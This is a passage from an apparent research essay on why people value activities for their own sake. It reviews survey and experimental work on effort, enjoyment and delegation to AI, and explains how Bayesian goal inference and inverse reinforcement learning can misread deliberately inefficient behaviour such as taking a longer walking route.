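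After these checks, the IKEA effect remains a moderate tendency to overvalue one's own finished work, though its cause is still disputed. *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, by Mochon, Norton and Ariely, comes closer to explaining why people choose to make things. It argues that making something leaves people feeling competent, and it found that people were more eager to do it after a blow to their self-image. Such a person wants to do the work herself, but she might be just as satisfied with another way of feeling competent.

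### Effort as a cost and as a reward

Psychologists have long held that people and animals choose the less demanding of two equally rewarding options. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, reviewed evidence that effort can also add value. They start from a standard formula for how much effort is worth making:

EV = Σ P(outcome) × value(outcome) + value(effort)

EV is the expected value of making a given effort, and P(outcome) is the chance that the effort leads to each outcome. Most models make the last term negative. Inzlicht and colleagues describe two ways to change this. Effort can raise the value of the outcome by a bonus of w × effort × value(outcome), where w is the weight the person gives to effort. Alternatively, effort can bring its own reward, whether or not the work succeeds.

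Suppose a chair is worth 10 points and takes 4 units of effort, each costing 1 point. Ann doesn't enjoy the work, but she values a chair more if she has worked on it herself, with w = 0.2. Her chair is worth 18 points to her, or 14 after the cost of the effort. Ben values the chair at 10 however it was made, but he gets 2 points of enjoyment from each unit of effort, so he also ends up with 14 after the cost. Both would rather build a chair than be given one worth 10.

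Ann and Ben choose differently when the work might fail. With a three in four chance of success, building is worth 9.5 points to Ann and 11.5 to Ben, so she would take the ready-made chair and he would still build. If the chair were certain to fall apart, Ann would lose 4 points by building it and Ben would gain 4, because only Ben values the activity apart from its result.

Inzlicht and colleagues found much more research on people like Ann than on people like Ben. They place the IKEA effect in Ann's group, and they call the evidence from mountaineers anecdotal. Some of the evidence for people like Ben comes from studies of a trait called need for cognition. People who score highly on it seek out hard thinking and need smaller rewards to do it. Justification after the fact does not easily explain this, because they choose the task before putting in any effort.

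Experience can also make effort attractive. In experiments, students and children rewarded for demanding tasks later persisted longer at unrelated ones. They may have learned to associate effort with reward, as a dog learns to associate a bell with food. If someone now enjoys effort even when no reward is coming, the effort has process value for her, however she came to enjoy it.

People donate more to charity when raising the money involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic. They decide beforehand, so they are not justifying past effort, but they may want to show how much they care. They are less willing to join a gruelling fundraiser when they can see an easy way to support the same cause.

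Neuroscience News' *Humans avoid wasted effort* describes a newer argument that people dislike wasted effort rather than effort in general. One piece of evidence is that people prefer the easiest option only when the rewards are equal. This doesn't settle the matter, because someone who disliked all effort would also work harder for a larger reward. Stronger evidence comes from studies in which people prefer doing something to sitting idle and are happier when busy. But these people may only want relief from boredom, which any absorbing task would provide.

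### Measuring enjoyment with time-use surveys

The economist F. Thomas Juster tried to measure the satisfaction people get from activities themselves, which he called "process benefits". In surveys from the 1970s and 1980s, he and his colleagues asked Americans how much they generally enjoyed various activities. People rated their jobs above watching television, which is surprising if work is only something people put up with for the pay.

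A general rating of enjoyment may reflect something other than the activity itself. Someone who says she loves cooking may be thinking of the meal, and someone who says he loves his job may be describing the person he hopes to be. Later researchers therefore asked about particular episodes. *National Time Accounting* uses diaries to record what people did and how they felt at the time, and Krueger (2007) replaced Juster's single enjoyment scale with several kinds of feeling. Krueger found that over four decades Americans came to spend less time on chores such as ironing and more on "neutral downtime" such as television, so people evidently do not spend all their free time on what they enjoy most.

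In *General Discussion*, which records economists' responses to Krueger's work, Lawrence Katz pointed out that how much people enjoy an activity on average differs from how much they would enjoy doing a little more of it. A woodworker may love her Saturday mornings at the bench but not want to stay for the afternoon. William Nordhaus raised the problem of people doing two things at once. If she listens to the radio while sanding, it is hard to tell which one she enjoys.

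Enjoyment also depends on what people believe about leisure. In the experiments reported in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, participants who were led to think of leisure as unproductive got less enjoyment from activities they did for their own sake. A low enjoyment score may therefore reflect guilt about leisure rather than the activity itself.

Time-use surveys support Juster's basic point that activities differ in how pleasant they are, apart from what they produce. But a climber in a blizzard would report very little pleasantness. A system that relied on pleasantness ratings would learn that people like chatting with friends but would miss most of what mountaineers value.

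### Telling the explanations apart

Someone who builds chairs with hand tools might want admiration, practice, exercise or the work itself. She might also continue because she can't bear to think her years on the hobby were a waste, though that wouldn't explain why she started. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people sometimes run marathons or solve Sudoku puzzles to signal something about their character, but think people also do so for pleasure.

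Each motive should lead people to give up the harder way under different conditions. A woodworker who wants admiration should switch to a power saw when nobody will know. If she wants only practice or exercise, she should give up hand tools once she can get the same benefit another way, just as a runner who wants only the health benefits would take a pill that provided them.

People who work in private may still care about their image of themselves. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2017) distinguish wanting to keep a good opinion of oneself from wanting an outcome and enjoying a process. A woodworker who thinks of herself as someone who never cuts corners will use the hand saw even when she is alone and bored. This motive is the hardest to separate from process value, because she would refuse an easier method just as someone who values the process would. How she feels during the work may be the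 best clue to her motive.

An AI system that infers goals from behaviour has to weigh the same explanations, and more observations of the same kind will not help it tell them apart. Suppose it considers love of the work, desire for admiration and practice equally likely, and each would lead the woodworker to use hand tools 90 per cent of the time. After she builds a hundred chairs by hand, the three explanations are still equally likely. The system then sees her use hand tools on a chair that nobody else will ever see. If she wanted admiration, she would do this only 10 per cent of the time, so the probability of that explanation falls from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. Love of the work and practice remain equally likely until the system learns what she does once she has nothing left to practise for.

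## Which activities people would keep from AI

Asking people whether they would hand over a task is another way to find out whether they want to do it themselves. Suits's man in the labyrinth revealed his aim when a friend offered him a helicopter ride. In several recent surveys, people considered a similar offer of help from a robot or an AI system. Enjoying a task makes people less willing to accept help with it, though the measured effect is usually modest.

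### Chores and pastimes

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted robots to do for them. They took about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow articles, and collected 50 ratings of each on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest.

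A low score may show that people value an activity, but it may also mean that a robot could not produce anything useful by doing it. A robot that plays someone's board game for them produces only a finished game. Cooking is harder to interpret because it produces a meal and some people love doing it. The survey covered more than 200 cooking activities, but an average can hide disagreement about them. A score of 5.5 could come from 50 people who are indifferent, or from 25 who very much want a robot to cook for them and 25 who would never allow it.

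Li and colleagues used the ratings to build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing robots. It contains the 909 activities people most wanted robots to do and 91 from an earlier benchmark. This is a sensible way to choose useful chores, but it leaves out most of the activities people would rather do themselves. The benchmark also defines each activity by its starting conditions and its goal, such as cooked food on a plate, so a robot would pass even if it made dinner for someone who had been looking forward to cooking it.

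### Tasks at work

Workers have mixed feelings about handing parts of their jobs to AI. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them, assuming it could do the whole task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Among workers who gave a rating of 3 or more, the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

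Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed. The correlation between enjoyment and the wish for automation was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite. This is weak, but slightly stronger than the correlation between worry about losing the job and the wish for automation (−0.22). Shao and colleagues asked about enjoyment and job security just before asking about automation, so both may have affected workers' answers more than they would on an ordinary working day.

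The task someone is doing also only weakly predicts whether they want to keep it. After the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much workers wanted automation. The share rose to about 40 per cent among 238 tasks selected for unusually consistent ratings and averages far from the overall mean, but selecting tasks this way almost guarantees a higher figure. An assistant that relied on the average preference for each task would therefore often be wrong about what an individual wants.

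Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1 per cent of tasks had an average above the midpoint. Several participants wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their work and leave the creative parts to them. One welcomed help with repetitive workflow but added "No content creation", and another used AI for research but made every design themselves. A third said they would never use AI to replace artists, which may reflect concern for artists' livelihoods more than enjoyment of drawing.

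In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a survey of software developers, one respondent did not want AI to write code because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Others worried that they would miss a chance to learn or become better engineers, so their objection is partly about a later result rather than the coding itself.

Other programmers are happy to have help writing code. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a field study in which 22 developers chose from a list the parts of their job they would most like AI to help with. Generating tests came first, and the most popular choices were generally monotonous or time-consuming. But writing and reworking code came fourth, ahead of writing documentation. The sample is small, and developers who want help with coding may still want to do most of it themselves.

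### Fulfilment and trust in everyday life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* extends these questions beyond paid work. The researchers surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one scenario from every area. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, compared with 1.93 for creative work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

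Participants also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the wish for automation varied with each answer when the other factors in the model stayed the same. The coefficient b, the expected difference in that wish for each one-point difference in the answer, was −0.077 for worry about fulfilment and 0.473 for trust in the AI.

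When all other answers are the same, the model predicts that the wish for automation will be about 0.31 points lower in someone extremely worried about fulfilment than in someone not at all worried, a gap of four points in worry. The same gap in trust predicts a difference of about 1.89 points, nearly half the scale. A second analysis, which treated the answers as ordered categories, found the same pattern. Each extra point of worry lowered the odds of choosing a higher level of automation by about 20 per cent, while each extra point of trust roughly tripled them.

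These figures are associations between people's answers, so they can't show what would happen if people's worry or trust changed. The researchers did not change either one, and they asked all the questions in the same sitting, so someone who had already decided to keep a task may have reported low trust and high worry because of that decision. The coefficient for worry may also be too small, because the model holds constant how far people want the AI to take the lead when working with a human. A keen cook who wants to run the kitchen will give a low answer to that question too, so holding it constant removes part of the effect of wanting to cook.

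Worry about fulfilment is also an imperfect measure of process value. A person can enjoy planning a holiday without fearing that life would be duller if an AI did it. The researchers asked people how they felt about doing tasks they had done before, but left the answers out of the regression. People who wanted little or no automation could also tick "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason, but the paper does not report how many did.

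The choice of scenarios probably also makes trust seem more important. None of them involves playing a game or a sport, and most describe tasks that produce something useful, such as a travel booking or a packing list. The scenario about hobby projects is about finding instructions, not carrying them out. Few people book flights for fun, and a mistaken booking can be expensive, so it makes sense to ask whether the AI is reliable. Trust should matter much less to someone doing a crossword, who would turn down the answers even if they were certain to be right.

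Many participants wanted to share the work. They gave 2,156 usable descriptions of how the AI should do a task. They asked for assistance or collaboration in 66.2 per cent of these, asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result in 48.0 per cent, and asked for both in 25.6 per cent. People who wanted no automation never saw this question, so the answers exclude those most determined to do a task themselves. People can also want to stay involved because they want control. One participant wanted the AI to act alone but to ask for approval before confirming an appointment, which suggests concern about the outcome more than enjoyment of scheduling.

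### Weighing another person's enjoyment

At work, the person who enjoys a task often doesn't decide who will do it. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that managers, software vendors and technical teams usually decide. They had 202 workers rate 171 tasks for qualities such as happiness, creativity and freedom, then used a language model to simulate ratings for 10,131 tasks and a patent-based index to identify tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up. The results suggest that AI may reach some of the most enjoyable tasks first.

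The tasks most exposed to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks depended more on emotional awareness and contact with other people. Most of these differences also appeared when the researchers used only the human ratings, but the one for creativity did not, so the results for happiness and freedom are more reliable. Even so, the researchers counted average differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Exposure does not measure what workers want, since an AI may be able to do a task that nobody chooses to give it.

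Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, studied how people make this choice on someone else's behalf. In their first experiment, 200 people played managers who assigned projects to either a human worker or an AI. Each project came with two numbers. One gave the difference between the human's expected accuracy and the AI's, from −35 to 35 points. The other said how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). Each participant made 63 decisions, and the researchers fitted this model to them:

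P(human) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × accuracy difference + b₂ × enjoyment)

P(human) is the probability of choosing the human, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term b₀ is any general leaning towards the human or the AI, while b₁ and b₂ are the weights that participants gave to accuracy and enjoyment. Dividing b₁ by b₂ gives the "exchange rate", the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy. A higher rate means that enjoyment counts for less relative to accuracy. The rate was about 3.5, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human had to enjoy the project about 35 points more to make up for it.

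The figure of 3.5 is meaningful only relative to the scales. If enjoyment had run from −10 to 10 and people had made the same choices, the exchange rate would have been about 0.35. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. The rate was 3.01 for projects the worker would like less than their usual task and 4.05 for projects they would like more, so participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one. A manager who reasons this way would more readily protect a worker from dull checking than preserve the part of the job the worker loves.

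A second experiment, with 600 new participants, labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. The maximum enjoyment of 100 points could therefore make up for about 34 points of accuracy at low stakes, but only about 16 at high stakes.

The experiments show that people will give up some accuracy for a stranger's enjoyment, at least when they lose nothing by it. The participants came from an online survey platform and made each decision about a different imaginary worker, so they never had to face someone who resented losing a favourite task. Seeing only two numbers may also have encouraged them to use both. Most importantly, the researchers gave them the worker's enjoyment as a number, so they didn't have to infer it. A real manager or AI assistant would have to work it out before weighing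 it.

People may also weigh their own enjoyment differently at work than in their free time. A manager has to consider what the organisation needs from a project, and a hobbyist doesn't. Collins and colleagues compared one work task with another, so their exchange rate doesn't show how people would weigh enjoyment in their free time.

### How language models weigh enjoyment

Collins and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to 21 language models and asked each to make every decision 40 times. Most of the models gave some weight to the worker's enjoyment. In the experiment without stakes, 13 of them had exchange rates significantly different from people's, and 8 of these, with rates of about 4 to 25, gave enjoyment less weight than people did. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker, with a small adjustment for enjoyment. Grok 4.20 mainly chose the human when the human was both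 more accurate and likely to enjoy the project.

Eighteen models weighed pleasant and unpleasant work differently. Twelve gave more weight to unpleasant work, as people did, and six gave more weight to pleasant work. If a company let a model assign projects, switching models could therefore change how it treats its staff.

Stakes affected the models much more than they affected people. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes, 19 gave it less. The exchange rate rose by about 3.2 between low and high stakes for people, compared with a median of 18.1 for the models. At high stakes, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, always favored the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

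These results suggest that language models can take a person's enjoyment of a task into account when told about it. They do not show whether a model would infer that enjoyment from an ordinary request, where the user is unlikely to give it a score. The results also show that the weight a model gives to enjoyment can depend greatly on how the task is described. An assistant that mistook a hobby for high-stakes work might give the person's enjoyment almost no weight, even if it had correctly recognised that enjoyment.

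### Choices with real consequences

Surveys and imaginary projects may not predict what people do when the choice affects their own lives. Studies of lottery winners test whether people keep working when they need the money less. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from the United States and Sweden in which 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Winners were more likely to keep working if their jobs were psychologically rewarding or work was central to their identity.

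Many Swedish lottery winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. This fits Katz's observation that enjoying an activity is different from wanting more of it. A person may want to keep a job while handing over much of it.

The lottery studies are stronger evidence about having a job than about enjoying the tasks in it, because a job also brings status, daily structure and a sense of shared purpose. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, though their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had probably been suffering from the stigma of being out of work, which has little to do with missing any particular task.

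The review also covers activities outside paid work. Studies of older adults link hobbies to better mental health, and some find benefits from as little as an hour of volunteering a week. These results cannot show that people value the activities for their own sake, since exercise, company and feeling useful could all contribute to the benefits. None of the studies tested what happens when an AI takes over a hobby.

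Both the activity and having a choice about it seem to matter. People who retire voluntarily report better physical and mental health than those who feel forced out, even when researchers control for income and earlier health. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home. An assistant could not have told which of these mothers were content just from knowing how they spent their days.

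## How goal inference misreads deliberate inefficiency

Researchers can survey people about which activities they want to keep, but a system that only watches people has to infer this from their behavior. A walker who takes a long path up a hill when a short one leads to the same summit may be enjoying the walk, but she may also be lost or avoiding a bull. Most goal inference methods model a sensible person as taking an efficient route, so they tend to explain her choice as a mistake or a hidden errand.

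### From actions to goals

The maze model of Baker and colleagues is an example of Bayesian inverse planning. The observer begins with a list of candidate goals and a prior for each, then works out how someone with each goal would plan. This gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if that were the goal. Bayes' rule combines the two, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the updated belief:

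P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

When the person acts again, the updated belief serves as the new prior.

In one of the mazes, a wall stands between the moving figure and goal B. If the wall has a gap but the figure walks around the wall, an observer should doubt that the figure is heading for B, because going through the gap would have been quicker. The people who watched the animation did doubt it. When the wall was solid, the same detour gave them much less reason to rule out B.

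This inference works because the observer expects efficient movement, and current systems assume the same. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a goal recogniser that scores actions by how efficiently they use resources to reach each candidate goal, and treats optimal plans as the most rational. A goal gets a high probability only if the person's actions are a good way of reaching it, so a roundabout walk gives no destination a high probability.

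The list of goals can also leave out the person's actual goal. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), Bayesian methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Its own method infers short computer programs that describe a task, including its subgoals, the order of its steps and any limits on movement. Such a program could include a rule like "stay on the ridge", but not the walker's reason for following it. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. The model's estimates may well reflect the fact that people walk for pleasure, but this helps only if enjoying the walk is one of the goals under consideration.

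### What a long walk could mean

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that gives her a single fixed destination can explain this only as noise, by lowering the rationality parameter β. They therefore tested two richer models, one in which people can change destination and another in which they can stop somewhere on the way.

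In the first experiment, the single-goal model matched people's judgements best at β = 0.5, with a correlation of 0.82. The model with changing goals reached 0.97 at β = 2, and the one with stops on the way reached 0.93 at β = 2.5. The lower β means that the single-goal model treated more of the behaviour as noise, largely because it had no other way to explain it. Neither of the richer models allows for someone who likes walking. Participants also had little reason to consider that possibility, because the instructions said that each figure was an alien moving towards a goal.

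Suppose that reaching the summit is worth 10 points to the walker, the short path costs her 1 point and the long path costs 3. If nothing else matters to her, the short path is worth 9 points and the long path 7. With β = 1, the noisy-choice rule says that she will take the long path with a probability of only 0.12. An observer who sees her take it could explain this in at least five ways:

| Explanation | What the observer supposes | Probability of the long path |
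|---|---|---|
| Noise | She picks a path at random (β = 0) | 0.50 |
| Hidden outcome | A hut on the long path serves a lunch worth 4 points to her | 0.88 |
| False belief | She thinks the short path would cost her 5 points | 0.88 |
| Unseen constraint | She cannot use the short path | 1.00 |
| Process value | The long walk is itself worth 4 points to her | 0.88 |

Some systems can already account for false beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models people as planning from what they believe about the world, and infers their beliefs and goals together. If the walker wrongly thinks a landslide has blocked the short path, showing her a map should change her route.

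She may also not have found the short path yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, and points out that earlier work on modelling human feedback assumes that a person's way of acting doesn't change. Once she discovers the short path, she should switch to it, unless she takes the long one because she enjoys it.

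### Three walks up the hill

The simplest comparison is between process value and the outcome-only model with β = 1. If the long walk is worth 4 points in itself, the long path is worth 11 points and the short path still 9, so the walker takes the long one with a probability of 0.88. Suppose the observer starts with a 0.10 probability that she values the walk. After she takes the long path once, the two products are:

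- process value: 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088
- outcome-only: 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.108

One long walk raises the observer's belief that the person values the walking itself from 0.10 to about 0.45. After three long walks, that belief reaches 0.98.

The observer learns this quickly only because there is one alternative and it fits badly. Suppose instead that all five explanations in the table start with a probability of 0.20. Three long walks then show that something favours the long path, but not what it is. The probability of noise falls to 0.04, but process value rises only to 0.22, still tied with a hidden lunch and a false belief. An unseen constraint becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.31.

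The table describes added value. If the summit instead had conditional value, meaning that it counted only when she reached it by the long path, she would take that path more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An observer could then easily conclude that the short path was closed to her, which makes conditional value especially easy to mistake for a constraint that someone else has imposed.

### When noise hides the pattern

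Without adding any new explanations, the observer can make the outcome-only model fit the long walks better by lowering β. At β = 0, the model predicts the long path half the time. Three long walks then raise the probability of process value from 0.10 to only about 0.38, compared with 0.98 when β stayed at 1. A system using the lower β would infer that the walker most likely doesn't care which path she takes, and might treat sending her up the short one as harmless.

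Observing more walks solves this problem, because someone choosing at random should take the short path about half the time. If the walker takes the long path ten times in a row, the probability that they value the process rises to 0.97.

If β can be negative, observing more walks does not help. At β = −1, the noisy-choice rule describes someone who tends to choose whatever is worse for her. The outcome-only model then gives the long path a probability of 0.88, exactly the same as the process-value model does. Every sequence of path choices has the same probability under both models, so the observer's belief stays at 0.10. Her path choices cannot show whether she likes the walk or keeps acting against her own interests.

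Other choices might distinguish a walker who values only the summit but chooses perversely from one who also values the long walk. If staying at home is worth 0 points, a walker with β = −1 who valued only the summit would stay at home 99.9 per cent of the time, because home is the worst of her three options. A walker who valued both the summit and the long walk would almost always go out. But if she does go out, an observer could still claim that she values only the summit, by supposing that she decides sensibly whether to go out but perversely which path to take.

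### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can always save an explanation in this way. The paper divides a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all of their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a planner and reward function that satisfy p(R) = π.

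The proof is that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the person's reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This is also a problem for an assistant that has to act on its conclusions, because whatever it does, its shortfall under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

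Preferring the simplest explanation can still lead to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit the behavior. In one, a walker wants nothing and happens to take the long path. In another, she gets a reward only for what she actually does.

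If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, the opposite planner paired with the opposite reward function also fits it and is about as simple. For example, a walker with β = −1 who values the summit and dislikes effort behaves exactly like one with β = 1 who dislikes the summit and enjoys effort.

An observer who can explain any action by saying that the person valued it for its own sake will never find a mistake. Such an observer could assign the walker a reward for everything she does. If she slipped in the mud, the observer would conclude that she wanted to. Adding process value to the possible explanations helps only if the observer also has some idea of which activities people are likely to value.

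The theorem applies to observers who make no assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing out that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and that people disagree about what is rational. Simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, so their results apply only to languages they consider reasonable.

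They call the result "no reason for despair", because a few assumptions about planners and rewards may be enough to let an observer infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are more likely. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

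### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

In the summit example, suppose the observer knows how many points the summit is worth and how many each path subtracts, and assumes that β = 1. If the walker takes the long path 88 per cent of the time, it must be worth about 2 points more to her than the short one, since log(0.88/0.12) is about 2. Without any extras, the long path would be worth 2 points less than the short one, so something about it must be worth about 4 points to her. The observer still doesn't know whether this is the walking or the lunch.

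The calculation depends on knowing the other values, because choices reveal only the differences between values. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, such as staying at home. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make bad predictions when circumstances change. In their extreme example, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For the walker, this gives about −0.13 for the long path and −2.13 for the short one. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly but don't show how she feels about summits or walking.

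A less serious ambiguity is that the predicted choices stay the same if the observer doubles every value and halves β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. According to the paper, an observer cannot distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game. The paper's method solves the problem by fixing the overall size of the rewards. Even if that size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of the features.

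Relative importance is enough to tell whether the walker counts walking as a benefit or a cost, provided that walking is one of the features. Virk and colleagues also assume that players tend to choose better options over worse ones. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but it rules out the walker with β = −1 before the observer has seen any behaviour.

Observing people in different circumstances can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover rewards, up to a constant, by watching someone in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways. Suppose that in the summit example, mud raises the long path's penalty from 3 points to 6. A walker who values the walk at 4 points will now take the long path with probability 0.27. One who values only the summit and has β = −1 will take it with probability 0.99, because the mud makes it an even worse choice.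 Observing a few muddy days would distinguish these two explanations, which is impossible from dry days alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that new environments do not necessarily help if people could be irrational in any way, because an observer could always claim that mud changes how the walker makes decisions. But if the observer limits the kinds of irrationality it considers, it can choose the most informative situations. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an observer that asks a person for demonstrations in the environments that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

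Which environment is most informative depends on what the observer wants to learn. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated players who lose a point each time they uncover a hidden value and then choose a route through a branching tree. The aim was to infer how far ahead the players planned and how many values they could remember, and no single tree was best for every purpose. Similarly, an observer who wants to know whether the walker loves lunch or walking can learn more from watching her on a hill where the long path has no hut.

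### Learning from people who are not optimal

An observer also has to decide what mistakes people are likely to make. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They compared an observer that knew a person's bias with one that assumed the person's mistakes were random. The second observer often inferred the person's goals so poorly that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

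The observer with the correct model sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, the observer began with four equally likely reward functions. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half its uncertainty, but watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. The far-sighted driver merged between two other cars whatever her preferences. The short-sighted driver did the same unless she cared a lot about speed, when she went off the road to overtake the car in front.

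Random errors can be useful for a similar reason. A perfectly rational walker always takes the long path, whether she prefers it by a tenth of a point or by ten points. With β = 1, a walker who prefers it by a tenth of a point takes it only slightly more than half the time, so an observer can tell from her short walks that the preference is weak.

In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noise. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function, so these results do not show how easily an observer could identify the biases of real people.

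A walker who takes the long path because she enjoys it is choosing what is best for her, so process value is not a bias. But a noise model makes the same kind of error with her as with a short-sighted driver, because it treats a consistent pattern as a series of accidents. If the observer's model includes process value, her long walks become evidence about what she wants.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of setting β wrongly. With little data, the method worked best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they really were, and slightly underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it. However, a low β also slows the discovery of process value. If both the outcome-only model and the process-value model use β = 0.5, three long walks raise the probability of process value to 0.69 instead of 0.98. The probability still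 rises, so a slightly low β does much less damage than leaving out process value entirely.

Lowering β only for certain choices is riskier. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β when a choice is likely to reflect a bias, so that it has less influence on the learned reward. This makes sense if the observer can recognise biases, but a system that treated the choice of a long walk as a bias would discount the evidence that the walker enjoys it.

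*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own rationality value, because a person demonstrating a task may pay attention to some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. With this method, a walker who has shown a robot how to get to the top could also show it which parts of the route she likes, as long as the robot can represent them.

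Another approach avoids modelling people's errors in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect demonstrators and a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, and under some conditions the method can recover the right set even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also show that two standard methods, one based on noisy choice and the other on ranking demonstrators, can infer a wrong reward function in cases where their own method comes arbitrarily close to the right set.

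In the summit example, a walker who always takes the long path loses 2 points each time under the outcome-only reward function. If the observer assumes that she never loses more than half a point, the observer has to reject this reward function and find something on the long path that she values. If the observer allows losses of up to 3 points, the outcome-only reward function remains possible. So does one that gives every option the same value, because then no choice can be a mistake. Kim and colleagues take the limits as given, but for someone with a hobby, setting the limit already requires judging how much of the extra effort is a loss to her.

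## How people recognise that an activity is its own aim

When a dancer crosses the same patch of floor again and again without getting anywhere, onlookers conclude that she means to move that way, not that she is lost. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people must share some assumptions about what others want, and experiments with adults, children and infants suggest what a few of those assumptions are.

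### When the movement looks like the goal

In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) studied when adults decide that someone's goal is simply to move in a certain way. They call this a movement-based goal, as opposed to an external goal such as reaching a place or picking up an object.

In one experiment, 128 adults watched a cartoon character called Tim jump, slide left and come back, jump, slide right and come back, then jump and slide left again. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Everyone thought Tim was moving intentionally. All 26 who saw the balls said he meant to sort them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 said he meant to make the movements themselves, 33 said he had an external goal, such as reaching for something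 high up, and a few thought he was dancing or exercising.

Participants then saw Tim's next move and said whether they had expected it. One yellow ball remained, and Tim had to go left to sort it but right to continue the pattern of his movements. Only 2 of the 26 people who had seen the balls gave answers that fitted the pattern. Among those who had seen the empty space, 36 of the 43 who named only a movement-based goal expected the pattern to continue. Of the 26 who named an external goal, 15 expected this, which is no better than chance.

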